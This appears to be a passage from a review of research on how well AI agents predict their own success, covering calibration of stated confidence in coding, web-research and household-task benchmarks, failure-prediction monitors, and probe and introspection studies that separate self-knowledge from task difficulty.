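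Asking another company's model for an estimate wouldn't have helped much. If an estimate above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the three models made the same forecast on 87 of the 100 tasks before the repair, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. Combining the estimates from before and after the repair gave mixed results. Taking the higher estimate ranked GPT's tasks better than using either estimate alone, with an AUROC of 0.68, but raised its overconfidence to 44 points. Taking the lower estimate led to less overconfidence than the ordinary review for GPT and Claude but ranked the tasks no better.

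Favoritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the high estimates either. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own. Both also rated GPT's patches higher. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's and 72% for its own. GPT solved more of the full set of tasks than Gemini did, so these ratings may reflect a real difference in quality.

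### Asking the reviewing agent to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues observed that agents asked in an ordinary review whether a patch was correct listed its good points and seldom tried to show that it was wrong. In an alternative prompt, the researchers told the agent that its job was to find problems. It had to explore the context, search for edge cases and gaps, and report what it found before giving a probability.

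On a task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalog, the program failed to return one type of book identifier in its search results. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program requests from its database. In an ordinary review, the agent gave this small change an 85% chance of success. The agent looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function, which assembles the results, would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. Reviewing for bugs took 23.4 steps per patch instead of 12.7, and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

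The prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models. It may have helped the agent find faults in the bad patches, in which case its estimates should fall more for failures than for successes. Or it may have lowered the agent's estimates regardless of patch quality. To distinguish these explanations, Kaddour and colleagues compared the average drop for patches that passed and patches that failed.

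| | Drop for patches that passed | Drop for patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount whether the patch worked or not, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have had about the same effect without any extra computation. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews gave much better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30 for the bug hunt. Kaddour and colleagues don't report whether they fitted the scaling on separate tasks. If they used the same tasks, the 0.01 makes the scaling look better than it is, but fitting only two numbers is unlikely to account for most of so large a gap.

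For Gemini and Claude, the larger drop on failed patches raised AUROC, which recalibration can't do. These differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Even if they are real, Claude's bug hunt only reached an AUROC of 0.64, the same as its forecasts before any code existed.

### Estimates made during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimates of its own success to improve partway through a repair, when it has found some of the relevant code and perhaps seen a test fail. They ran ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent could run code, and after every tool call it gave a new probability that it would succeed. The researchers told it that they would judge the accuracy of its estimates, not its success on the tasks. After submitting its fix, the agent gave a final estimate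 of whether the fix had worked.

Every configuration was overconfident throughout, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average. Only four of the ten configurations ranked the tasks significantly better in their final estimates than in their estimates after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

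The Sonnet models' rankings improved at first, then became worse than they had been at the start. A model's estimates rose quickly for tasks it would eventually solve and more slowly for tasks it would fail, but the estimates for failed tasks later caught up. A Sonnet agent thus became more confident as it worked on a bug, even when it was making no progress. Several Sonnet models' rankings improved considerably after the agents submitted and reviewed their fixes.

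Barkan and colleagues also expected reasoning models to be better at predicting success, because their training might reward noticing and correcting mistakes. Those models did no better than the others, and some did worse. GPT-5.1 with reasoning at medium effort was the only OpenAI configuration whose ranking didn't improve during the work.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. They cut off the record of each repair at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps and showed each partial record to a separate agent. They prompted this agent to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion.

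| Part of the run shown | GPT: mean estimate / AUROC | Gemini: mean estimate / AUROC | Claude: mean estimate / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| 50% | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| 75% | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |

All three models' estimates fell, and Claude's fell far enough to make it underconfident, at 17% against a true success rate of 27%. GPT's estimates looked much better calibrated at 75% than at 25%, with ECE down from 0.32 to 0.19, because they had moved towards the true success rate. But its AUROC stayed close to chance, so GPT was no better at telling which attempts would fail.

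The growing doubt was therefore a poor predictor of failure. Estimates fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and at each point the averages for eventual successes and eventual failures were within 0.05 of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs, by an average of 0.46, than in failed ones, by 0.38. Stopping the runs with the steepest declines would therefore have tended to cut off a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Gemini's ranking improved from chance level to 0.64, but this was based on only 22 successes.

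### Searches that change direction

Web research, like software repair, can be a long task, with an agent reading dozens of pages to find a single answer. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with between 27 billion and one trillion parameters. The models answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online; 289 from its Chinese counterpart; and 157 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per run, and stated its confidence at every step.

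Agents' stated confidence at the last step predicted success well. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and question set and ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Halfway through a run, the average was only 0.60, and 90% of the way through it was still below 0.70. Measures based on token probabilities did worse. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

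In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose student won the prize. It combined the clues only on its fourth search, which led to Francis L. Bartels of Ghana's Mfantsipim School. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% during the first four searches and reached 95% by the end. The agent gave up the searches that the early figures described, so those figures contained little information about the answer it would eventually find.

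Li and colleagues call this path switching. They detected it with a list of phrases such as "let me try a different approach". This method missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators found but had almost no false positives. At least one switch occurred in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the steps before the last switch and reached 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. The ranking of runs improved after the last switch for easy, medium and hard questions.

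This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the steps after a run's last switch tend to come late in the run, when confidence is more informative anyway. An agent also can't know at the time that a switch will be its last. To show that switching itself makes the early estimates less reliable, a researcher would have to compare steps at the same stage of similar runs, or prevent some agents from switching.

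The wording of the question is another reason to be careful with the early figures. In the main experiment, the prompt asked how likely the next action was to bring back relevant information. An agent can search well in a run that still fails, so even a perfect answer to that question might be a poor guide to the outcome. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, with one model on the two BrowseComp sets, and again found weak early estimates that improved sharply at the end. The wording therefore can't fully explain the weak early estimates, at least for that model.

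They also tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Commands can create or delete files, so an agent that makes a mistake can't always start over as easily as one that has only read web pages. The detector found switches in half of the TerminalBench runs, with an average of about two per run. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence on the two kinds of task, with the research scores averaged over the three question sets.

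| Model and task | At 20% of the run | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, web research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7, TerminalBench | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, web research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, TerminalBench | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, web research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

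A score of 0.76 after a fifth of the run is far better than any mid-run result from Kaddour and colleagues, though both studies used coding tasks. The lasting effects of an agent's actions can't explain the difference, because edits to a repository persist just as the effects of terminal commands do. Part of the difference may come from the spread of difficulty in each benchmark, since a mix of very easy and very hard tasks is easier to rank.

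In web research, early confidence estimates are of little use for deciding which runs to halt. If a user halts every run whose confidence is below 80% at the halfway point, 68% of the halted runs would have failed. Since 62% of all runs fail, this rule is only slightly better than halting runs at random. When the same threshold is applied to final confidence, 95% of the runs below it have failed, but it identifies fewer than half of all failures. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. For two models on all three question sets, this gave higher accuracy than making the agent stop and reflect during the run, with about the same number of steps.

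Confidence was poorly calibrated even at the end, when ranking was good. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, while the true success rate was 31%. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, still more than twice the success rate.

### Elapsed steps as a rival forecast

Long runs often fail because an agent that is making no progress keeps going until its budget runs out, so the number of steps taken predicts failure to some extent. Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's own estimates add anything to this. They fitted a simple model that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far, and compared its predictions with the probability of success that the agent stated at each step.

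Two models had at most six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Two smaller models had up to 50 steps per task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. The gaps in the table are the mean stated probability minus the success rate of the runs still in progress, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

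| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were heavily overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 estimates. An average over all steps understates this for the two Qwen models because they were underconfident early on.

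The gap can grow even if an agent's forecasts don't rise, because successful runs tend to finish early and drop out of the average, so the remaining runs are increasingly failures. For Qwen2.5-32B, the published gaps and success rates imply an average forecast of about 49% at the first step and 45% at the sixth. Over the same steps, the success rate of the runs in progress fell from 66% to 13%. The forecasts hardly changed, though they should have fallen sharply simply because the agent was still working. Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts did rise. They must have averaged about 60% during the first ten steps and at least 83% during the last ten, when few of the remaining runs succeeded.

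On ALFWorld, the step count predicted success much better than the agents' own estimates. On Qwen3.5-9B's runs, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the agent's estimates. On Llama's runs, it was 0.77, compared with 0.29. Llama's estimates were worse than guessing because they were highest late in failing runs. The step count works well partly because ALFWorld's chores vary so much in difficulty. Qwen3.5-9B took 16 steps on average for the easiest type and nearly always succeeded, while it took 46 for the hardest and succeeded 13.5% of the time.

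The result was different on HotpotQA. Most of Qwen2.5-32B's runs had exactly three steps, so the step count did little to separate successful runs from failed ones. It scored 0.56 and the agent's estimates scored 0.59, a difference that isn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On Gemini's runs, which were even shorter, the step count was no better than chance. The agent's stated probabilities ranked the answers significantly better, although they were much worse calibrated. Whether it is worth asking an agent for its chances during a run therefore depends on the task, and a user can find out by comparing the agent's estimates with a step count.

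ALFWorld also includes an expert planner that can compute how many steps remain to the goal, which let Lin and colleagues locate errors, defined as steps that made the remaining plan longer. In runs with at least one error, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama. Both models had stated an average confidence of about 85% in that action. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later recovered, meaning that the remaining plan became as short as it had been before the error. But fewer than one in ten runs with an error ended in success, because the extra steps had used up too much of the step budget. To judge whether it will finish, an agent therefore has to track how many steps it has left as well as its distance from the goal.

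### Building a forecast from single steps

If agents are bad at judging a whole run, it might seem better to ask about one step at a time and combine the answers. If the steps were independent and an agent had probability pₜ of getting step t right, its chance of making no mistake in T steps would be

P(no mistake in T steps) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

Small errors in the probabilities for individual steps compound when the probabilities are multiplied. An agent that states 95% for each of four steps implies an 81% chance of getting all four right, but if its true success rate per step is 80%, the chance is 41%. Lin and colleagues saw this effect when they gave a model chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains.

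Steps in a real run aren't independent either. For two steps, the exact formula is

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between success on one and success on the other. When ρ is positive, good steps tend to come together in the same runs, and the simple product is too low. In Qwen3.5-9B's ALFWorld runs, the product of the true success rates of the first 20 steps was 0.49, but the agent got through 20 steps without an error 62% of the time. At 50 steps the figures were 0.14 and 27%. Perfectly calibrated confidence in every step would therefore still give the wrong probability for the run.

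The product of Qwen3.5-9B's stated step confidences ranked its runs well, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.53 for its direct estimates of success. However, each step multiplies the product by a number below 1, so it shrinks as a run gets longer and largely reflects the number of steps. It ranked the runs only about as well as the step counter did. Late in the runs, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success on the next action by 31 points and overestimated its chance on the whole task by 42.

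### Why the studies disagree

Whether confidence rises or falls during a repair seems to depend on who gives the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which could see its own plans and explanations, and found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident. Claude Opus 4.5 grew more doubtful when Kaddour and colleagues used an agent that had not done the work to read an unfinished run and look for signs of confusion. The studies also used different models, prompts and benchmarks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of who gives the estimate.

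Li and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, because they had an outside monitor judge the same runs as the working agent. GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7 as it answered BrowseComp questions, checking for patterns such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, the monitor's warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the working agent's confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence scored higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. The monitor was a newer model with its own instructions, so its early advantage may not come only from being an outside observer. Still, the first half of a run contained signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence didn't reflect.

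The value of a final estimate depends on the evidence the agent has by then. A web-research agent that has found a page matching every clue can be fairly sure of its answer, and final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.89 on BrowseComp. The average was 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where a web page is less likely to settle the question. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the agents that gave the ordinary review could read a patch but not test it, and their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. The agents in Barkan and colleagues' study could run code before submitting, which may be why some of them learned something from the work.

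The studies also differ in how they compare runs of different lengths. When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward. This kept every task in every average, so the rise they found for the Sonnet models is a real change in the estimates. Lin and colleagues averaged only over runs still in progress. This matches the situation an engineer faces, but it mixes changes in the forecasts with changes in which runs are left. Kaddour and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of each run's final length. That fraction is unknown until the run ends, so an engineer would have to guess the run's length to apply a rule such as "check at 50%."

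The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these experiments. The repair studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Lin and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 28 August 2026, but only on HotpotQA, where its runs averaged 2.7 steps. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated, with an average calibration gap of 0.25 compared with 0.13, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily predict its own success better.

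## Do these forecasts reflect self-knowledge or only task difficulty?

Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts of whether its software repairs would succeed, made before it wrote any code, had an AUROC of 0.64. The model may have some knowledge of its own strengths, or it may only recognize that some bugs are harder than others, which a good programmer could do without knowing anything about Claude. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the same problem affects P(IK), since a model trained to predict whether it knows an answer could be learning how hard the question is in general.

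An engineer with one agent can use either kind of forecast to decide whether to start a run. If she is choosing between two agents, she needs to know what each is good at, because general difficulty lowers the chances of both and gives her no reason to prefer either.

### Two Django tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing django-10914 in nine runs and django-10973 in one. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a 0.9 chance of success and every run of the second a 0.1 chance, without looking at any of the runs. The 20 runs contain ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs of one success and one failure.

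| Pair | Number | Order of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easier bug, failure on the harder one | 81 | Correct |
| Success and failure on the same bug | 18 | Tied |
| Success on the harder bug, failure on the easier one | 1 | Wrong |

Ties count half, so the pooled AUROC, computed over all the runs together, is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in which both runs are on the same bug. These pairs are all tied, so it is 0.50. The predictor can identify the harder bug, but it can't tell which runs on the same bug will fail.

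With more tasks, the within-task AUROC is an average weighted by the number of pairs. If task u has Sᵤ successful runs and Fᵤ failed ones, and Aᵤ is the AUROC between them,

within-task AUROC = Σ SᵤFᵤAᵤ / Σ SᵤFᵤ.

Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails have no such pairs and drop out. If w is the share of all pairs that come from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks).

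In the Django example, w is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as tasks are added, because each new task adds only a few pairs among its own attempts and many pairs with attempts at other tasks. For one model that attempted 500 tasks ten times each, w was 0.07%.

### What repeated runs show

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both scores on four collections of repeated runs. The first contains about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models using SWE-agent, a scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools). The second contains 67,000 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder, and the third contains 6,834 runs by 17 models on LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains. The fourth contains 5,000 runs from each of two open models whose activations the researchers could read.

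Some collections include several models, so the researchers treated each combination of a model and a task as a unit. In more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled scores, the two runs came from different units. A pooled AUROC on such data therefore measures almost only the ability to tell units apart.

The researchers demonstrated this with a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task in its other runs. They compared it with classifiers that read the first few turns of the current run. The table gives the results for the SWE-agent runs.

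| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the other runs (oracle) | 0.945 | 0.50 |
| Bug report and name of the repository | 0.598 | 0.50 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The classifiers did learn something from the run itself, but slowly. Among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the rise was not entirely due to shorter runs dropping out of the later rows. On Qwen3-Coder's runs, the within-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns, while the pooled score of about 0.66 would have suggested a moderately useful monitor.

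Monitors from other research groups did no better early on. EarlyEval, a system for predicting failure in unfinished runs, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on Qwen3-Coder's tasks before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was 0.50 at that point and stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. Across the monitors the researchers tested, most early within-task scores fell between 0.50 and 0.55, well below the level at which stopping runs early became worthwhile in their simulations.

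A model might contain signs of failure that don't show in its actions. To check, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the runs of the two open models and fitted probes to their activations after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both. The same activations almost perfectly predicted which repository the agent was working on and how long the run had become. The probe scored 1.00 on a deliberately planted signal of the outcome, so the method could find a strong signal. For one of the models, the data ruled out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker effect.

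Failures were easier to foresee in weaker agents. On LiveClawBench, the within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest of the 17 models and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Perhaps weak agents fail in visible ways, such as repeating a command that has already failed, but the models differ in many ways besides ability, so the study doesn't show why.

These results also affect how to interpret coding agents' mid-run estimates. Kaddour and colleagues ran each repair only once, so their data can't be used to compare runs of the same task. They also cut runs at fractions of their final length, which can leak information about how the runs ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a monitor called Automata scored 0.63 when it read the first quarter of each run, but 0.57 when it read a fixed number of turns of similar length. Predicting from the run's final length alone scored 0.61.

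### Chance and self-knowledge

Even a perfect self-forecast would score 0.50 within tasks, as the oracle does. Before an attempt, all runs of a task are identical, with the same model, prompt and files. They diverge later, mainly because the model samples its words at random. A perfect self-forecast would be the model's true success rate on the task, which the oracle estimates from other runs, so it would give every run of that task the same number.

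Whether a particular run will fail and whether a model has self-knowledge are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The first matters to someone deciding whether to stop a run in progress, but early in the run it may not have an answer yet, because the outcome depends on random choices the agent hasn't made. The second is about whether the model can predict its success rates on different tasks better than an outsider can. A model may be able to do this even if it can't tell which runs of the same task will succeed. Good scores pooled across tasks don't establish that it can, because an outsider who judges the tasks' difficulty might score just as well.

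Comparing the two open models suggests how much a model could know about itself beyond general task difficulty. Both attempted the same 500 tasks, and their success rates on each task had a correlation of 0.863. A linear prediction from one model's success rates would therefore account for about three quarters of the variation in the other's (0.863² ≈ 0.74). The remaining quarter includes both each model's own strengths and weaknesses and the noise from measuring each success rate with only ten runs.

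### Predictions from the task alone

An outsider doesn't need another model's results to estimate difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted success on coding tasks with item response theory, a method that testing organizations use for exams such as the SAT. Each agent a has an ability θₐ, each task t has a difficulty βₜ, and

P(agent a solves task t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₐ − βₜ))).

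An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Ge and colleagues estimated ability and difficulty from published results, then trained a linear model to predict a task's difficulty from its features. Some features came from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Others were grades that a language model gave the task on criteria such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. Ge and colleagues tested the predictions on tasks they had held back.

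| Information used (AUROC) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Agent's ability and grades for the problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Agent's ability and all task features | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Abilities and difficulties fitted to all the results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

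The 0.841 result depends on information that no agent has beforehand, including the correct patch. It is fairer to compare a self-forecast with the 0.786 from the problem statement, although an agent that explores the repository first would see more than the statement. On GSO, where agents must make software run nearly as fast as an expert's version, the problem statement didn't help with prediction at all.

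The first row shows another way to score well without predicting anything about tasks. Ge and colleagues computed AUROC over the results of many agents, so a predictor raises its score by ranking a strong agent's success above a weak agent's failure. Ranking by agent strength alone gives 0.656 on SWE-bench Pro, slightly more than the 0.64 that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. But Claude's score came from one model's attempts, where knowing which agents are strong doesn't help, so we can't tell from these figures whether Claude or the outsider was the better forecaster.

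Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, worked out why this happens. A success by agent a on task t ranks above a failure by agent a′ on task t′ when

θₐ − θₐ′ > β̂ₜ − β̂ₜ′,

where β̂ is the predicted difficulty. If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the right side is zero and the ranking depends only on which agent is stronger. They tried this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks with 497 agents. One constant difficulty for every task scored 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark scored 0.806, though this can't order any two tasks within a benchmark. Even shuffling the true difficulties among the tasks left a score of 0.610.

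To remove these effects, Krsteski and Meyer compared tasks only with others from the same benchmark and measured rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relationship. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason through each task description, then measured how uncertain several small open models were about each next word of that reasoning. Predictions based on this uncertainty and other features of the task had a correlation of 0.399 with how difficult the tasks were for agents. The correlation fell to 0.225 on benchmarks left out of the training. The length of the description alone gave a correlation of about 0.1. An outside predictor can therefore foresee some of a task's difficulty with little compute, but much less than pooled scores suggest.

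Some of a task's difficulty can come from information the agent isn't shown. Krsteski and Meyer's method rated another Django bug, django-14725, as close to average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. OpenAI had audited the task and found that its description left out necessary information. A model with complete knowledge of its own abilities could still misjudge its chance of solving such a task.

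### Two models with different training

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from difficulty using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training data. One had trained on four copies of a high-quality collection of text, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers gave each model a P(IK) head trained on its own trivia results, then looked at the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B answered correctly.

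| Set of questions | Mean forecast by A | Mean forecast by B |
|---|---|---|
| A right, B wrong | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B right, A wrong | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions it could answer. General difficulty can't produce this pattern, because it would push both models' forecasts in the same direction. But the gap is only about six points, and each head had seen only its own model's results. Perhaps A's head had learned from A's results which topics A was good at, and an outsider could learn the same thing from them.

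In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's results as well as its own. They trained P(IK) heads on A's results, starting once from A and once from B, and did the same with B's results. The table shows the AUROC for all four combinations.

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster built from A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Forecaster built from B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

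B had an advantage in predicting itself, but A did not. Kadavath and colleagues call the result mixed. One way to read it is that B makes a slightly better forecaster of either model, which would hide A's advantage and exaggerate B's. Averaging the two self-advantages cancels any such general superiority:

½ × [(0.8633 − 0.8631) + (0.8717 − 0.8460)] ≈ 0.013.

By this calculation, using the model itself as the forecaster added about 0.01 to an AUROC of about 0.86. A different model with the same record of results forecast nearly as accurately. Two models are too few to answer the question, though, and these two shared much of their training text. Models with less in common might show a larger difference.

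### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a similar comparison using probes on three models of similar size: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's activations as it read the question, and separate probes on the activations of Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model reading the same question. They trained every probe on whether Llama had answered correctly. They then repeated the procedure to predict Qwen's and Gemma's correctness.

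On full test sets, the outside probes matched the model's own probe for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on math problems. Earlier studies took similar results as evidence against self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues, who found that a predictor trained on the answers of several models did about as well as probes specific to one model.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that this conclusion was premature, because any two of their models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. If a probe on Gemma's activations can predict whether Gemma will succeed, it can also predict Llama's success most of the time, even without any information specific to Llama.

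They then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On all three sets of factual questions, every model's own probe now beat the outside probes, by about 5%. On math there was still no advantage. The factual advantage grew through the model's successive layers, which would fit gradual retrieval of a fact from memory. One model may hold a fact that another lacks, whereas a math problem may be about equally hard for all models of similar ability, which would also explain why only the factual questions revealed a difference.

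The test somewhat disadvantages the outside probe, which predicts Llama's success from Gemma's activations. On questions where the two models disagree, Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, so any signal of Gemma's own success that helped the probe during training now makes it less accurate. Part of the 5% gap may come from this effect. But the effect could only occur if Gemma's activations held information specific to Gemma. Since the gap appeared whichever model was the target, the experiment is good evidence that such information exists for factual questions. It is weaker evidence that the information would improve forecasts on an ordinary mix of questions, where the advantage mostly disappeared.

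A probe also shows only what a researcher can extract from a model, and the weak stated forecasts on trivia suggest that models often don't use that information when asked to predict their own success.

### Predicting one's own behavior

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested self-knowledge through the model's own replies. They count a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. One of their examples is "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". A model could learn this from a lot of negative feedback on multiplication, as could anyone else who saw that feedback. Without such feedback, the knowledge might be introspective.

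The experiments asked models to predict simpler facts about their replies to a prompt, such as whether the number they gave would be even or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models could not write out any reasoning first. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

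Researchers trained models to predict their own replies, then trained other models on the same examples to predict those replies. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, though GPT-4o was the more capable model. The researchers also changed a model's behavior with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions shifted towards its new behavior, which a memorized description of the old behavior wouldn't explain.

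Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally computing its reply and then identifying the relevant property. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections. First, the models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the result may not apply to models without that training. Second, two models with different training data or built-in tendencies may predict the same replies with different accuracy for reasons unrelated to introspection. The experiment with altered behavior partly answers the second objection, because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself.

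A larger problem for self-forecasts is that none of these questions was about success. A model could simulate its reply to a trivia question perfectly without knowing whether the reply was true. It also could not simulate a repair that takes 70 tool calls, because the run depends on what the tools return. Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction failed even on tasks such as writing a story, where the correct prediction depends on a long output.

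*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes knowing whether one will be right from knowing what one will say. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Most of the models tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, but the correlation was at most 0.32. Surface cues, such as the length of the question, could explain some of this correlation. Several models still showed an effect after a statistical correction for some of those cues, but the correction can't account for unmeasured cues, and no outside predictor was tested on the same game.

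The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a multiple-choice question from the earlier test, but not the answer it gave. It is told that its answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To do this, it has to work out what it would have answered. Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed, so in a control version the model is told only that its first answer was lost.

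Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best closed only about a quarter of the gap between the control rate and 100%. A model could also change its answers more often without anticipating anything, by choosing at random or adding noise to its choice. Most models picked the correct answer too often for random choice to explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 spread their probabilities more evenly over the options than in the earlier test, so added noise could explain their changes. GPT-4.1 provided the best evidence of self-modeling, because its probabilities became more concentrated and it usually switched to what had been its second choice.

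GPT-4.1 was also noticeably worse than GPT-4o at deciding which questions to delegate. Anticipating an answer and judging whether it will be correct seem to be at least partly separate abilities, so it is risky to use the Second Chance Game or Binder and colleagues' experiments as evidence about self-forecasts.

### What a decisive test needs

A convincing test of self-knowledge would compare two agents that solve about the same number of tasks but not the same ones. If one agent were much stronger, or both failed on the same tasks, a forecaster could do well by knowing only the agents' overall ability and the tasks' general difficulty. The researcher would also have to run each agent several times on each task. If two agents each have a 50% chance of fixing a bug, single runs will disagree half the time by luck, and no forecaster could predict which agent would succeed. A bug that one agent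 fixes in eight runs out of ten and the other in two is much better evidence of a real difference.

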